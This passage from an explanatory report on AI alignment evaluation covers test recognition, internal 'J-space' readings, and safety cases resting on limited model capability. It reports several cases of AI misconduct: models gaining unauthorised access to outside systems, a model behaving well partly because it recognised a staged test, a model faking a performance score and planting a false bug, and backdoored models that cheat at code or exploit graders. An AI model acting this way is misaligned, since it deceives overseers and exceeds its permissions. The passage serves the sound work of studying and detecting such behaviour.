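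Tests can also overstate the risks a model would take, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed this was acting as it would in an exercise, which is much less serious than noticing that the systems were real and carrying on. Evaluators therefore need evidence of what the model believed as well as a record of what it did.

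A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that a scenario looks like a test, but it may also suspect this without writing it down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for such suspicions in the J-space, the internal patterns tied to words a model is inclined to say. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, while reading a scenario staged to tempt it into serious misconduct, took the situation to be artificial before it had written anything.

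Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the ordinary version of this test. When the researchers suppressed the signs that it recognised the test, it misbehaved in a small minority of runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on that recognition. In most runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons, so recognition wasn't the only thing restraining it.

Suppressing these patterns might have affected more than the model's belief about the test. For example, it could have made the model worse at considering hypothetical outcomes. The resulting rate of misconduct is therefore not a direct estimate of what the model would do in a real case. But the result shows that a model can score perfectly on a staged test and still have a tendency to misbehave.

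### Looking for aims inside the model

Internal readings can also reveal aims that a model doesn't mention. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. Anthropic reports that "realistic" appeared in the J-space as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In another check, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to plant a fake one. "Panic" appeared when it changed its plan.

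In both of these checks, an attentive reader of the files could have caught the model anyway. Readings would be more useful if they could reveal an aim before the model acts on it, and researchers have tested this on models with implanted aims. One was MacDiarmid's model, which had learned to cheat at programming and had words such as "fraud" in its J-space when it began answering ordinary requests for code. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such words in a version without the harmful training. Later safety training reduced their number but did not eliminate them. This signal was absent on requests unrelated to programming, which fits the model's misconduct being confined to programming.

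Another was the model that adds chocolate to banana bread to get higher scores from the systems that grade its answers. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in its J-space most often on questions that gave it a chance to exploit a supposed flaw in those systems. In a version without the hidden aim, neither word appeared on any question. When the researchers used the simpler method to read the misaligned model's middle layers, they found neither word.

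These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone who inspects an unfamiliar model has to interpret the words without that knowledge, and a single word can have opposite meanings. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was planting a false bug, but also when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that somebody had given it fabricated search results and when Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a scenario was staged. A monitor that flagged every appearance of "fake" would therefore flag models for detecting deception as well as for deceiving.

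Swapping or removing a pattern, as in the spider experiment, helps with this problem because it shows what the pattern does, while a reading alone shows only that the pattern is present. In the maze study, Arghal and colleagues trained a small program to decode the model's activations. This method has the same limit, because a decoder can find information that a model never uses. The program recovered a rough map of the maze, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The map can explain a move that looks aimless, because the model may have been heading for where the map wrongly placed the goal.

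Finding no warning sign in a model's J-space is weak evidence that the model has good aims. Gurnee and colleagues expect that misconduct might bypass the J-space once a model has practised it enough, just as writing fluent Spanish bypasses it.

### How much of a safety case rests on limited skill?

Developers have to combine such evidence into a judgement about whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into separate claims. One, mainly about skill, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another, mainly about goals, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Others concern the harm from known problems and the safeguards that would limit it.

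Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

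The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change before publication.

Reassurance based on a model's lack of skill may not carry over to a more skilled successor, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1 per cent chance that it is skilled enough to act on them seriously, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 per cent. If a more skilled successor has a 50 per cent chance of being able to act, the risk rises to 2.5 per cent, fifty times as high, even though the evidence about its aims has not changed.

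Models' skill is increasing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The tasks mostly involve software and don't measure the ability to do harm unnoticed, but a safety case that depends on limited skill needs frequent revision when skill grows this fast.

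It also needs accurate measurements, and Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the level of skill at automating AI research that Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

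As models become more skilled, the case for their safety would have to depend more on evidence about their goals, which is less mature than evidence about their skill. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved a model's goals or taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

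### What an assessment should state separately

A single alignment score mixes abilities with goals. It can rise because a new model processes instructions more accurately, even if its priorities are unchanged. An assessment would be easier to interpret if it scored language skill, reasoning, goal-directedness and the goals themselves separately.

| Result | Suitable evidence | What to report with it |
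|---|---|---|
| Language skill | Tests of grammar and comprehension in every language and format that the other tests use | Instructions that the model misreads |
| Reasoning | New problems with answers that a program or an expert can check | Whether success survives rewording, and whether it depends on a written chain of thought |
| Goal-directedness | The share of its measured ability that the model uses on longer tasks | Who set the goal, and how the testers checked that the model did its best on the small tasks |
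| Which goals | Choices in which the likely goals lead to different actions | Wording sensitivity, goal sensitivity, side effects, and any sign that the model recognised the test |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because testers can compare only the goals they have thought of. They should therefore report the choice, the conditions and the rate. For model A, they might report that the model deleted a folder in 90 per cent of 200 runs when other copies existed and in 8 per cent of 200 runs when none did, and that the style of the request made almost no difference. They might add that they didn't establish whether the model was protecting the data or avoiding blame.
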